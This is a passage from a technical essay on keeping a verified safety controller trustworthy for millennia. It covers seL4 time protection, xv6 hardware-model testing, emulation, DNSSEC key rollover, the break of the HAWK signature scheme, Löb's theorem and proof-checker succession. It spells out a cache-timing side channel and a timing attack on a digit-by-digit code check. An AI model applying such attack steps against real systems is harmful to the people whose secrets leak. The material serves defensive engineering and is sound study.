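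The conversion was part of a function that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had kept the function partly because they were reluctant to change software that worked. Simulating the new flight path with the real guidance unit would probably have exposed the fault, but nobody had done so. The same reluctance is an argument for leaving the valve's monitor unchanged for 10,000 years, but the argument is sound only while the pressures, switches and people around the monitor stay within the limits its builders assumed.

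### Time as a missing part of the model

Ariane's code depended on the rocket's speed staying within a certain range, but an assumption can also be about something the model omits. Suppose the plant replaces key A with a six-digit code, and the software checks the digits in order and stops at the first wrong one. A thief who can time the refusals precisely will notice a slightly longer delay whenever another digit is right. The thief can then find the code in at most 60 guesses, ten for each digit, rather than up to a million. A proof that the valve opens only for the correct code would still hold, because it doesn't cover how long the software takes to respond.

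seL4 had a gap of this kind. Its proofs of confidentiality, completed in 2013, show that one program can't learn another's secrets through the kernel's ordinary operations, but they leave out processor timing. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains how that lets information escape through the cache, a small, fast memory that programs share:

1. A spying program reads some of its own data, which the processor copies into the cache.
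2. Another program runs and uses its own memory. The cache has limited room, so this pushes out some of the spy's data.
3. The spy reads its data again and times each read. The slow ones reveal which parts of memory the other program used.

The remedy is called time protection. The kernel divides the larger caches between programs so that they never compete for the same space, and it clears the smaller ones whenever it switches from one program to another. It also makes each switch take a fixed time, since the time needed for clearing could leak information. Researchers built this for seL4 and tested it on ARM and x86 processors in 2019. They later moved it to RISC-V, an open processor design, with extra hardware support.

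In their 2026 work, Sison and his colleagues are trying to prove that time protection is effective. They have connected seL4's abstract model to a formal theory of time protection, but in July the proof for that model was still in progress. Once it is finished, they will have to extend the result to the C code. They are also working on a harder case, in which one program may send messages to another but must learn nothing in return. If the two share memory for the messages, the sender can tell from timing whether the receiver has read them.

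On existing hardware, copying each message was slow, and reserving part of the cache wasted space. Clearing the shared part by loading other data over it still leaked information, and nobody could verify that method without a model of the cache's rules for discarding data. The team now uses an experimental processor whose cache can clear one section on command.

So engineers can extend a proof to cover an omitted assumption, but in this case they needed more than a decade and a different processor. The finished proof would also depend on a complete list of the parts of the processor that programs share. A later chip with one more shared component could reopen the leak even if seL4 did not change.

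Sison identifies another gap above the kernel. Programs that run on seL4 rely on its system calls behaving in certain ways, and in his view the existing proofs don't establish this in a form that proofs about those programs can use. A verified valve program running on a verified kernel could therefore still depend on an unproved assumption about the system calls.

### What the xv6 proof assumes about its processor

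The proof of xv6 by Kaashoek and Zeldovich covers more of the hardware than seL4's. It uses the official RISC-V model of the processor, to which the researchers added shared memory, a disk, other devices and power failures. In this model, eight cores run at once, and an interrupt or a power failure can occur at any moment. The verified version of seL4 runs on one core, relies partly on an unproved assumption that address translation is handled correctly, and excludes devices that write directly to memory.

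The official model also had a bug. An operating system keeps a table of the memory that each program may use, and the processor marks an entry when a program uses the memory it lists. In the model, one core could delete an entry and another could then restore it by writing its mark over the deletion. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered the bug because they could not complete a proof, and the model's maintainers agreed that it was an error.

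Proof is good at exposing a model that assumes worse hardware behavior than the software can tolerate. But if the model assumes better behavior than the real hardware provides, the theorem only becomes easier to prove, and the error goes unnoticed. To find errors of this second kind, the researchers ran 77 small tests on a software emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulation of another processor, and checked whether their model allowed every result. They found 35 discrepancies.

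Many were harmless, such as different starting values in registers. Two were serious:

- The model's disk carried out requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them.
- The model's cores all saw changes to memory in one consistent order, but real cores can briefly read old values.

The researchers corrected the model and repaired the proofs. Without those tests, they could have completed a correct proof that didn't apply to any real computer.

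Testing had also misled xv6's original programmers, because they had run it only on the emulator, which by default lets the hardware mark table entries. The RISC-V standard leaves this feature off until the software enables it. xv6 never did, so it would have failed on a processor that followed the standard. The proof exposed the mistake because it used the standard's rule.

| Matter | What the xv6 proof does with it |
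|---|---|
| Several cores, interrupts and power cuts | Covers them, as the model describes them |
| Memory that returns a value nobody wrote, as after a bit flip | Assumes it never happens |
| A power cut during a disk write | Assumes that each sector is written completely or not at all |
| The cache of address translations | Assumes one particular size and layout |
| Whether the system ever responds | Doesn't cover it |
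| Whether one program can learn another's secrets, by timing or otherwise | Doesn't cover it |

The physical board also lacks some features that xv6 uses, because it follows an earlier version of the standard. A plant that bought that board would not get the theorem's guarantee, even though the board was one of the machines used to check the model.

Correcting a wrong assumption is becoming quick, though discovering the error is harder. The researchers updated the official processor model three times during the project, and AI agents repaired the proofs in 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours of work. A valve team with similar tools could correct its hardware model within days of learning that it was wrong.

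### Checking assumptions while the safeguard runs

The safeguard can easily test some of its own assumptions. The valve's computer can measure how long each key switch takes to report, compare the three processors' answers, and check that every number is within its expected range. The A380 landing-gear software that Daniels worked on recorded each corrupted value it found, so engineers could in principle compare the real rate of bit flips with the rate they had assumed.

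Ariane 5 shows that a system must also respond safely when it detects a false assumption. Its guidance unit detected that the number was out of range and shut down, which led to the rocket's destruction. The valve's monitor needs a response that is safe even when the cause of the problem is unknown. Holding the valve shut meets this requirement only if the plant also has a mechanical relief valve that opens by itself at a dangerous pressure.

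The bigger limitation is that engineers can monitor only the assumptions they have thought of. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some assumption about the valve's surroundings fails dangerously during its life. If 90% of that risk comes from assumptions on the engineers' list, and monitors catch 99% of those failures in time, the remaining risk is

10% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 1.1%

Perfect monitors would reduce the risk only to 1%, because the remainder comes from assumptions that nobody listed. Extending the list to cover 99% of the risk, with the same imperfect monitors, would reduce it to about 0.2%. Once its monitors are fairly good, the plant gains more by searching for missing assumptions than by improving the monitors further.

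Some assumptions are also hard to monitor even when listed. No sensor on the valve can detect whether someone has copied a key, or whether the two key holders now take orders from the same person.

### Measuring how far the risk can fall

The most important number for random faults is the fraction that copies share. As with shared bugs in proof checkers, engineers would need about 300 faults in one processor, none of them shared, to show that this fraction was below 1%. Showing that it was below three in a million would take a million faults, again with none shared. No single plant will ever have that many, but companies with millions of processors might. They could run the same calculations on chips from different makers and publish how often two gave the same wrong answer. Counts of bit flips from aircraft would help in the same way.

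Wrong assumptions are harder to count, because the dangerous ones are those that nobody has found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their solution would work here. Two teams search separately for differences between a hardware model and the real machine. If the first finds n₁, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

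n₁ × n₂ / m

If one team finds 35 differences, the other finds 40, and 28 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 47, so about three remain. If only seven are found by both, the estimated total is 200, and about 130 remain.

The estimate will usually be too low because both teams tend to find the easy differences and miss the obscure ones. Repeating the exercise with each new version of a model would still show whether the estimated number of undiscovered differences was falling. If it kept falling as teams and tools improved, that would support the view that effort can make this risk very small. If each new processor brought as many undiscovered differences as the last, the risk would depend mainly on how often the plant had to change its hardware.

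## Whether the trusted base can be left unchanged for millennia

If every new processor brings its own undiscovered faults, the plant could try never to change its processor, proof checker, logic or signature scheme. In the earlier example, keeping one base for 10,000 years instead of installing a new one each century cut the valve's total chance of failure from about 10% to about 0.6%. But that calculation assumed that a sound base stays sound for as long as the plant uses it.

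### The case for freezing the base

Replacing the trusted base can introduce a standing error that the old one didn't have. People have used and attacked the old base for years, so its remaining faults are probably obscure, while a new base has had much less scrutiny.

Hardware wears out, which is the obvious objection to freezing the trusted base. Supporters of freezing can answer with emulation, in which a program on a new computer imitates an old one closely enough to run its software. The valve's code, checker and stored proofs could then stay the same, byte for byte, while the hardware changed.

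IBM researchers worked out a detailed scheme of this kind for archives. Lorie (2000), in *Long-Term Archiving of Digital Information*, imagines someone in 2100 who wants to run a program written for a computer of 2000. An earlier proposal was to store a description of the old computer and let people in 2100 write the emulator. Lorie objects that the description would have to be perfect and complete, and that nobody could check the emulator once the last old computer had gone. His plan moves the difficult work to the present:

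1. In 2000, engineers define a simple imaginary computer, the Universal Virtual Computer (UVC). Nobody ever has to build it.
2. While the old computer still works, they write an emulator of it in the UVC's instructions.
3. They store the emulator with the original software.
4. In 2100, other engineers write an interpreter, a program that carries out the UVC's instructions on their own machine.
5. The interpreter runs the emulator, and the emulator runs the old software.

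The interpreter takes little work to write. The version in Lorie and van Diessen (2005), *UVC*, has 25 instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Its memory has no fixed word size and its registers hold numbers of any length, so it doesn't favour any real processor. Engineers can check each new interpreter by running the same programs on it and on the previous generation's. That comparison would miss a fault both share, so the valve's engineers should also store a set of test programs with their correct answers and run them on every later interpreter.

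### What emulation moves into the emulator

Under emulation, the plant's trusted base includes the stored emulator, the interpreter, the compiler that built the interpreter, and the new processor. Part of this base is frozen, but it depends on parts that change with every generation of machines.

This is still an improvement, because engineers can prove each new interpreter correct against the same short definition. But the definition has to be complete. The UVC's entry for division doesn't specify what happens when the divisor is zero, so two careful programmers could write interpreters that behave differently. Lorie and van Diessen themselves call it unrealistic to claim that the UVC will never change, and they have every archived file carry a version number.

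Switches and motors are harder to emulate than arithmetic. Lorie's solution is an abstract device. To print, the old software produces a simple grid of dots, and engineers in 2100 write a program that sends the grid to whatever printers they have. The valve would need an abstract key switch and an abstract motor, and the old proofs wouldn't cover the code that connects these to the real switch and motor.

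Timing is also a problem, because none of the UVC's 25 instructions reads a clock and its designers treated speed as secondary. Gladney (2004), who developed Lorie's idea further, thought the most difficult cases were programs that do several things at once, depend on real time and act on the physical world, as a robot's software does, and left them to future work. The valve's controller is one of these cases. The proof checker only has to read a file and accept or reject it, and it can take an hour to do so. Emulation is therefore a good way to preserve the checker, but it is doubtful for the controller.

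### How a frozen base goes wrong

Even perfect emulation preserves the old software's faults. A plant that had frozen Lean's official kernel in June 2026 would still have the nine faults that Lean's developers dealt with that summer, which are now publicly documented.

Hardware can't be kept unchanged for long. Lorie points out that obsolete machines are hard to keep in working order. If the valve uses three processors and each lasts 20 years on average, it will need about 1,500 of them over 10,000 years. Stored spares would also decay, so someone would have to keep a factory making the same chip for longer than writing has existed.

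The specification can also stop matching the world. *AGI and Lock-in* describes this problem for AI systems, whose goals usually have to be defined in terms of other concepts. If the meaning of those concepts shifts, it is unclear what happens to the goal. Suppose the valve's specification requires keys A and B to be "present", which at first means that two people have each turned a metal key. Centuries later the plant replaces the keys with passwords, and one person learns both. Every proof still holds, but the valve no longer requires two people to agree. The frozen specification cannot express the difference because it represents the keys only as two true-or-false values.

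### Signatures that people learn to forge

Cryptography gives the clearest evidence that a trusted base can fail without changing. The valve's computer must distinguish genuine updates from forgeries. Code that provably obeys the safety policy is safe whoever sent it, but no proof can show that the plant's managers approved a new specification or checker. The managers therefore sign these files with a secret key, and the valve's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. The plant then has to trust that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, which no one has proved for any signature scheme in common use.

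HAWK is a recent example of how such trust can fail. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed this signature scheme to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes now in use. In June 2023, the designers entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (14 May 2026) that HAWK had reached the third round after 18 months of evaluation.

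On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with some guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in the grid could attack the scheme, but it had left open whether HAWK's grid had one that could be found efficiently. Claude found one, which cut the expected work of recovering the secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

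Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security they had expected. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Their notice on HAWK's website, *Hawk*, says that doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive with other lattice schemes. No product used HAWK, so the attack did no damage.

Another of HAWK's security claims had already failed in June. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, showed that HAWK lacked some extra protections that its specification had claimed based on a published analysis. Several of these protections must hold even when an attacker chooses the public key, but HAWK's verifier barely checks whether a key is valid.

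HAWK was a young scheme, and young schemes often fail. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) followed the 69 schemes, mostly for encryption, that entered an earlier NIST competition in 2017. By November 2023, researchers had broken 33 of them, meaning that the smallest version was easier to attack than NIST's minimum allowed. Of the 48 that survived the first round of public review, 12 were broken in the next five years. Those 12 included 10 of the 28 survivors that NIST had selected for its second round.

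If a quarter of the remaining schemes were broken every five years, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would last a century. The real rate probably drops as schemes age, since the weakest tend to be broken first. Bernstein mentions a more pessimistic model in which every scheme is breakable and the chance that someone has found the break approaches 100% as people keep searching. He doubts that anyone could test this model, because its supporters can always reply that an unbroken scheme needs more time.

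Bernstein hypothesizes that faster schemes tend to be less secure. If he is right, the valve has an advantage over a website, because a plant that sends one update every two years can use a slow scheme with very long keys.

A broken signature scheme is also hard to replace. A new public key sent to the valve must carry a signature that the valve's computer accepts, so anyone who can forge the old signature can send their own key. The plant therefore has to introduce the next scheme while the old one is still secure, or have people carry the new key to the valve by hand. It could also require two signatures on every file, from schemes based on different mathematics. Breaking one scheme would then not be enough to forge a file's signatures, and the plant would have time to replace the broken scheme. The mathematics must differ because schemes that rely on similar problems can be broken together.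 Bernstein notes that this happened to four of the schemes that NIST selected in 2019.

### Comparing the two risks

Let h be the chance that a frozen base becomes wrong in any one century, and q the chance that a replacement is flawed. If every fault is fatal, the risks compound as they did for updates. Over 100 centuries,

failure if frozen = 1 − (1 − h)¹⁰⁰

failure if replaced every century = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰

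| h or q | Failure over 100 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The plant should replace its base if h is 1% and q is 0.1%, and freeze it if those values are reversed.

This comparison overstates the case for replacement because it ignores the chance that a new base goes wrong during its own century of service. If an old base is no more likely to go wrong than a new one, replacing it on a schedule adds q without any benefit. Scheduled replacement makes sense only if the risk rises with age, as it does when parts become scarce or attackers accumulate knowledge.

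Suppose the chance of going wrong is a in a base's first century, 2a in its second, and so on. A base that serves for T centuries then carries a risk of q when it arrives and aT(T + 1)/2 afterwards. The plant uses 100/T such bases, so the expected number of failures is

(100/T) × (q + aT(T + 1)/2)

which is smallest when T = √(2q/a). With q = 10⁻³ and a = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the best interval is ten centuries.

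| New base | Total failure |
|---|---|
| Every century | 9.7% |
| Every ten centuries | 2.1% |
| Never | 9.7% |

The bigger omission is repair. Suppose the plant leaves its base alone until someone finds a fault, and people find nine faults in ten before they do harm. If h is 1% and each repair has a 1% chance of being flawed, the risk per century is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11%

Leaving the base alone but staying ready to repair it carries a total risk of about 10% over 100 centuries. Never touching it raises the risk to 63%, and replacing it every century raises it to about 87% if each replacement has the same 1% chance of being flawed. On these numbers, the first policy looks best.

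Staying ready to replace the base is the difficult part. After a few quiet centuries, nobody at the plant will have replaced one or met anyone who has. If lost skill raises the chance of a flawed repair from 1% to 20%, the total rises from 10% to about 24%. The plant could limit this by having each generation of engineers prepare and test a replacement without installing it.

The formulas also treat each replacement as an independent chance of error, though mistakes are often correlated. A mistake that every base inherits, such as a misreading of the two-key rule, counts only once, but running the old and new bases side by side won't reveal it.

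Nor does the plant have to treat the whole base alike, because h and q differ from part to part.

| Part of the base | What makes a frozen one go wrong | A sensible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Someone finds a contradiction | Keep it, since decades of use have produced none |
| Proof checker | Someone finds a soundness bug | Keep it under emulation and add other checkers beside it |
| Processor | It wears out and nobody makes it any more | Replace it while the old one still works |
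| Signature scheme | Someone learns to forge signatures | Use two at once and replace each before it breaks |
| Specification | Its terms no longer match the plant | Review it often and change it rarely |

### A careful replacement

The internet has twice replaced a small but critical part of its own trusted base. The domain name system (DNS) turns names into network addresses, and a single root key stands behind the signatures on its records. Resolvers, the computers that look up names, store the public half of that key. The most recent replacement is nearly complete:

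- **July 2024:** IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) published the new key so that software makers could start distributing it.
- **January 2025:** The new key appeared in the DNS itself. Resolvers that update automatically had to see it for 30 days before trusting it.
- **11 October 2026:** The new key took over the signing.
- **January to March 2027:** By the timetable in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the old key will be revoked on 11 January and disappear from the root on 22 March.

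In July 2026 ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, reported that over 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key. It warned that networks without the key would no longer be able to look up names. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch went as planned, although ICANN was still assessing reports of affected systems.

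The first replacement went less smoothly. Engineers had scheduled it for October 2017, but it took place in 2018. Verisign (2026) recalls that the signals meant to show resolvers' readiness were contradictory, and that some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used. SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a set of slides for network operators, supports replacing the key regularly because planned maintenance is safer than an emergency replacement.

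Both replacements changed only the key and kept the same kind of signature. A plant that replaces a checker or a processor needs a longer procedure:

1. **Change one layer at a time.** The engineers might run the old checker on the new processor for some years before they introduce a new checker. If results then differ, they know where to look.
2. **Run old and new together.** Both get every real request, along with simulated ones for situations that seldom occur.
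3. **Recheck every stored proof.** If the new checker rejects a proof that the old one accepted, one of them is wrong, and a past update may be unsafe.
4. **Try false proofs.** The engineers alter stored theorems to make them false and confirm that the new checker accepts no proof of them.
5. **Require agreement.** During the overlap, the plant installs an update only if both checkers accept it, and people investigate every disagreement.
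6. **Keep a way back.** The old base stays in working order after the new one takes over.

Rechecking the stored proofs does not test whether a new checker rejects false ones. If each of 5,000 updates needed ten theorems, the new checker would have to accept 50,000 proofs. That looks thorough, so testing with false proofs is easy to skip, but a broken checker that accepts everything would also pass. Rechecking can expose a soundness bug in the old checker, but only false proofs can expose one in the new checker.

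Engineers can check the compiler with diverse double-compiling, in which they rebuild it from source through a second, unrelated compiler and compare the result with the original bit for bit.

The plant could also make the agreement rule permanent and never retire the old checker. An extra checker can't let in a false proof that the old one would have stopped, so adding one barely raises the risk of a bad update. But the old checker will block any update whose proof needs a logic it doesn't support, so the plant would eventually have to choose between retiring it and giving up such updates.

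How long the plant should keep the old base usable, in case it needs to revert, depends on how quickly faults are found. With the regular drills assumed earlier, a fault is found after six months on average, and 95% of faults would be found within about a year and a half. If the drills lapse and the average is 50 years, the plant would have to keep the old base usable for 150 years for the same assurance.

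Signature keys are an exception. An old checker is harmless in storage, but if the valve's computer still accepts an old key after someone has learned to forge its signatures, attackers can get in through the route kept for reverting to an earlier version. That is a good reason for the DNS to revoke its old key after only three months.

### What old software and archives can show

No software is a century old, so the evidence about millennia comes mostly from archives. Clay tablets have lasted for more than 4,000 years, but we see only the ones that survived, and nobody had to keep them running. Lorie argues that durable materials don't solve the problem, because a medium that lasts N years leaves people with the same problem in year N + 1. He proposes copying the data to new media periodically, which requires people to be there to do it.

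The UVC's history is discouraging, because a technically sound plan for the year 2100 lost most of its support within 15 years. Lorie and van Diessen reported a full implementation in use at the National Library of the Netherlands. But Rosenthal (2015) found that most preservation projects had chosen to convert files to newer formats, and he regards the UVC as a distraction from emulating the computers people used.

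Newer projects try to avoid relying on an unbroken chain of copying. *Long-term storage of digital information*, from the Norwegian research institute NR, describes a system that stores data and programs on photographic film. The film also carries a description, in ordinary text, of a simple abstract machine, so that future programmers and mathematicians can build it and run the programs. The Eternal Software Initiative, which appears on the website of the IOCCC programming contest, uses an architecture so simple that the steps for building it are supposed to fit on a napkin. Such designs could help a plant recover its checker after a collapse, but the valve has to keep working even if nobody reads the archive for 300 years.

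Measuring h directly would take far too long. If 1,000 independent systems each ran for 50 years on an unchanged base without a failure, the 95% upper limit on h would be about 0.6% per century. Even if h stayed constant as bases aged, the chance of failure over 10,000 years could still be as high as 45%, and 50 years of observation can't show whether h would stay constant over that time.

Estimating q is easier because every replacement is a trial, and organisations replace compilers, processors and keys all the time. About 3,000 independent replacements without a serious flaw would show that q is below 0.1%. These organisations could collect that many records within years if they published what they changed, how they checked it and what later went wrong.

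## What an old checker can prove about its replacement

Records like these would show how often a new base turns out to be flawed. Engineers could also make a flaw less likely by having the old checker verify a proof about the new one before they install it. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit what that proof can establish, but it can still establish more than people often assume.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

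Let T be the logic that the old checker implements. Both theorems apply if a program can recognise T's axioms and T can express basic arithmetic. T can then describe its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols, which a computer can store as a number. We write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", T ⊬ φ for "T does not prove φ", and ⊥ for the statement False. We write □φ for the statement, in T's language, that T proves φ. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥.

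Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent logic of this kind can prove its own consistency:

if T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥

The theorem now has a machine-checked proof of its own, in Isabelle, according to *50 years of proof assistants* (2025).

Löb's theorem is about trust. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), one logic trusts another about φ if it proves "if the other logic proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T can trust itself about φ only when it already proves φ:

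if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

This follows from Gödel's theorem in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged logic, T + ¬φ, proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T + ¬φ must be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

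Suppose the engineers want the old checker to confirm that everything T proves is true. Alfred Tarski showed that T can't express this in a single sentence, but the engineers could ask for a proof of □φ → φ separately for every φ. One of these statements is □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, if T proves that statement, it also proves ⊥, so T can't prove all of these statements unless it is inconsistent.

This limit matters little to the plant, because a logic's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence even if Gödel's theorem allowed one. An inconsistent logic proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

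### A new checker for the same logic

Most replacements need a more modest proof. Suppose the new checker is faster than the old one but should accept only the same theorems. The engineers have to prove that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, some proof of φ exists that the old checker would accept. This is a statement about two programs, and proving it does not require showing that T is consistent.

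Take a toy checker with two rules:

- **Schema:** for any statement A, write "not A, or A".
- **Cut:** from "A or B" and "not A, or C", write "B or C".

The new version adds a third rule, Swap, which turns "A or B" into "B or A". If the engineers have already proved "the valve is shut or both keys are present", Swap reverses the order in one step. The old checker needs two steps:

1. Shut, or keys present (already proved).
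2. Not shut, or shut (Schema).
3. Keys present, or shut (Cut, from lines 1 and 2).

The same two steps work for any A and B, so we can turn any proof for the new checker into one for the old by replacing each Swap. Lean can check this argument:

```lean
inductive Fml
  | atom (n : Nat) | not (a : Fml) | or (a b : Fml)

inductive Old (ax : Fml → Prop) : Fml → Prop
  | given {a : Fml} : ax a → Old ax a
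  | schema (a : Fml) : Old ax (.or (.not a) a)
  | cut {a b c : Fml} :
      Old ax (.or a b) → Old ax (.or (.not a) c) → Old ax (.or b c)

inductive New (ax : Fml → Prop) : Fml → Prop
  | given {a : Fml} : ax a → New ax a
  | schema (a : Fml) : New ax (.or (.not a) a)
  | cut {a b c : Fml} :
      New ax (.or a b) → New ax (.or (.not a) c) → New ax (.or b c)
  | swap {a b : Fml} : New ax (.or a b) → New ax (.or b a)

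theorem nothing_new {ax : Fml → Prop} {a : Fml}
    (h : New ax a) : Old ax a := by
  induction h with
  | given h => exact .given h
  | schema a => exact .schema a
  | cut _ _ h₁ h₂ => exact .cut h₁ h₂
  | swap _ h => exact .cut h (.schema _)
```

The last line is the two-step replacement for Swap. In the theorem, `ax` stands for the axioms the checkers start from. These can be any statements, even contradictory ones, so the proof doesn't depend on their consistency. If the old checker's axioms are bad, the new checker has the same problem but doesn't make it worse.

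If a programmer had instead added a faulty rule that turns "A or B" into "B", the new checker could derive that both keys are present when nobody is at the valve. The proof would fail because no sequence of old steps leads to that conclusion.

The toy theorem covers only the rules. For a real checker, engineers also have to prove that the program follows its rules, and in most of the Lean faults of summer 2026 it did not. Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021) give such a proof in *Isabelle's Metalogic*. They formalised Isabelle's core logic, proved a checker correct against it, and ran the checker, which they call inefficient, on the proofs in a range of Isabelle theories.

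### Milawa's sequence of checkers

The proof assistant Milawa replaces its own checker ten times in this way. According to Kookamara's *Milawa*, a short account of the system, the first checker, A, is simple enough for people to verify by reading. A checks a proof about B, a more powerful checker, then B checks a proof about C, and so on.

In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) call the theorem required at each step the fidelity claim. It relates every new checker to the original one, so ten replacements don't weaken the guarantee. The second checker adds 26 rules, including Swap. By the eleventh, a single step can be a whole automated proof search. Milawa also generates each checker's running code from the definition that its fidelity claim is about, which closes the kind of gap between definition and code that Cedar has to cover with tests.

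The shortcuts save a great deal of work. Davis and Myreen took one moderately difficult theorem and tried to prove it at every level.

| Checker | Time to build the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 1.7 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Level 7 | 13 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Level 11 | 8 seconds | Under 3 minutes |

A fidelity claim guarantees that a proof for the original checker exists, but that proof may be too long to write down. In the toy example, replacing each Swap with two steps can double the length of a proof. If each of 100 successive replacement checkers added a similar shortcut, a proof for the last one could become 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as long when rewritten for the original checker.

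This complicates the plan to recheck old proofs whenever someone finds a bug. The plant would have to keep every checker in the sequence, with its fidelity proof, and rerun the sequence from the start, because it couldn't expand its recent proofs and run them through the original checker. For Milawa, the rerun takes five days. If someone corrected a bug in the original checker, the plant could tell from the first fidelity proof to fail which later checkers had lost their justification.

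The fidelity claim has the same gap as the two-key rule, because a checker that rejects everything satisfies both. Rechecking the stored proofs would expose such a checker.

### Showing that accepted statements are true

Fidelity doesn't establish that the old logic is right. To show that everything a checker accepts is true, engineers have to define what its statements mean and prove that each rule leads only from truths to truths. This is easy for the toy checker. If "A or B" and "not A, or C" are both true, then C is true when A is true, and B is true when A is false, so "B or C" is true either way. Lean can prove this because the toy logic is far weaker than Lean's own. For a logic as strong as the one used for the proof, Gödel's theorem means engineers have to assume something extra.

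Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, found two ways around this. HOL Light's kernel, about 400 lines long, implements higher-order logic (HOL). Harrison modelled most of the kernel inside HOL Light and proved two theorems about it:

- **HOL proves a weaker HOL consistent.** Without the axiom of infinity, every type in HOL can be a finite set. All of these fit inside one infinite set, which full HOL provides.
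- **A stronger HOL proves HOL consistent.** With the axiom of infinity, HOL has types of ever larger infinite sizes, and it can't prove that any set is big enough to contain them all. Harrison added an axiom that such a set exists, which standard set theory can prove.

He considers the weaker result useful in practice. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had come from renaming variables, and such bugs cause a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. But his model left out the rules for making definitions, and one of the past errors he mentions was in those rules.

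In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the definitions and produced a verified kernel in CakeML. That kernel is the basis for Candle, which is proved correct down to its machine code. They attached conditions to their theorems instead of adding an axiom. If some structure satisfies the basic axioms of set theory, HOL's rules lead only from truths to truths. If that structure also contains an infinite set, full HOL is consistent. HOL can prove both statements, but it can't prove that a structure meeting both conditions exists.

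Milawa needed no extra axiom because its logic is weaker than HOL. Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4, down to the machine code, that Milawa can only print true statements. They found two minor bugs in the original checker that many careful readers had missed. They don't see how either bug could have led to a false theorem, but that reading was supposed to justify trust in checker A.

| Proof | What it establishes | Extra assumption |
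|---|---|---|
| Harrison, first theorem | HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent | None beyond HOL |
| Harrison, second theorem | HOL's core, without definitions, is consistent | A set large enough to contain all of HOL's types |
| Kumar and colleagues | Full HOL is consistent | A model of set theory with an infinite set |
| Davis and Myreen | Milawa prints only true statements | None beyond HOL, but the processor model and operating system must be right |

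Harrison's result is circular in the same way as trust in con-leche, since a bug in HOL Light could have made it accept a false proof about itself. He thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would appear in this one proof, and he noted that Isabelle could recheck the proof.

### Moving to a stronger logic

Suppose the engineers want to replace T with a stronger logic, U, that includes T and can also prove T consistent. They can't prove fidelity, because U really does prove things that T doesn't. They might hope that T could at least prove "if T is consistent, so is U", but this fails too:

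1. If T proved that statement, U would prove it as well, because U includes T.
2. U also proves that T is consistent.
3. U would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.

So the old checker can't justify this kind of change, and people have to accept U on other evidence, such as decades of use without a contradiction.

Some new axioms are safer. Gödel proved that if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when mathematicians add the axiom of choice, which allows a choice from each of infinitely many sets at once. *50 years of proof assistants* describes a machine-checked version of this proof. Adding the axiom also doesn't make any new statements about whole numbers alone provable. The claim that a program gives the right answers is such a statement, because computers represent programs and their inputs as numbers.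 Adopting the axiom of choice would therefore not let a plant approve any valve code that it couldn't already approve.

### Machines that approve their own successors

AI researchers have studied a harder version of this problem, in which a machine designs its successor and has to decide whether to trust it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers machines that approve very similar successors, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

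Suppose each machine acts only after proving in T that the action is safe.

1. The first machine will switch on the second only if it can prove that everything the second does will be safe.
2. It knows that the second will do b only after proving in T that b is safe.
3. To conclude that b is safe, it needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every possible b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

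The first machine would have to work through all of its successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

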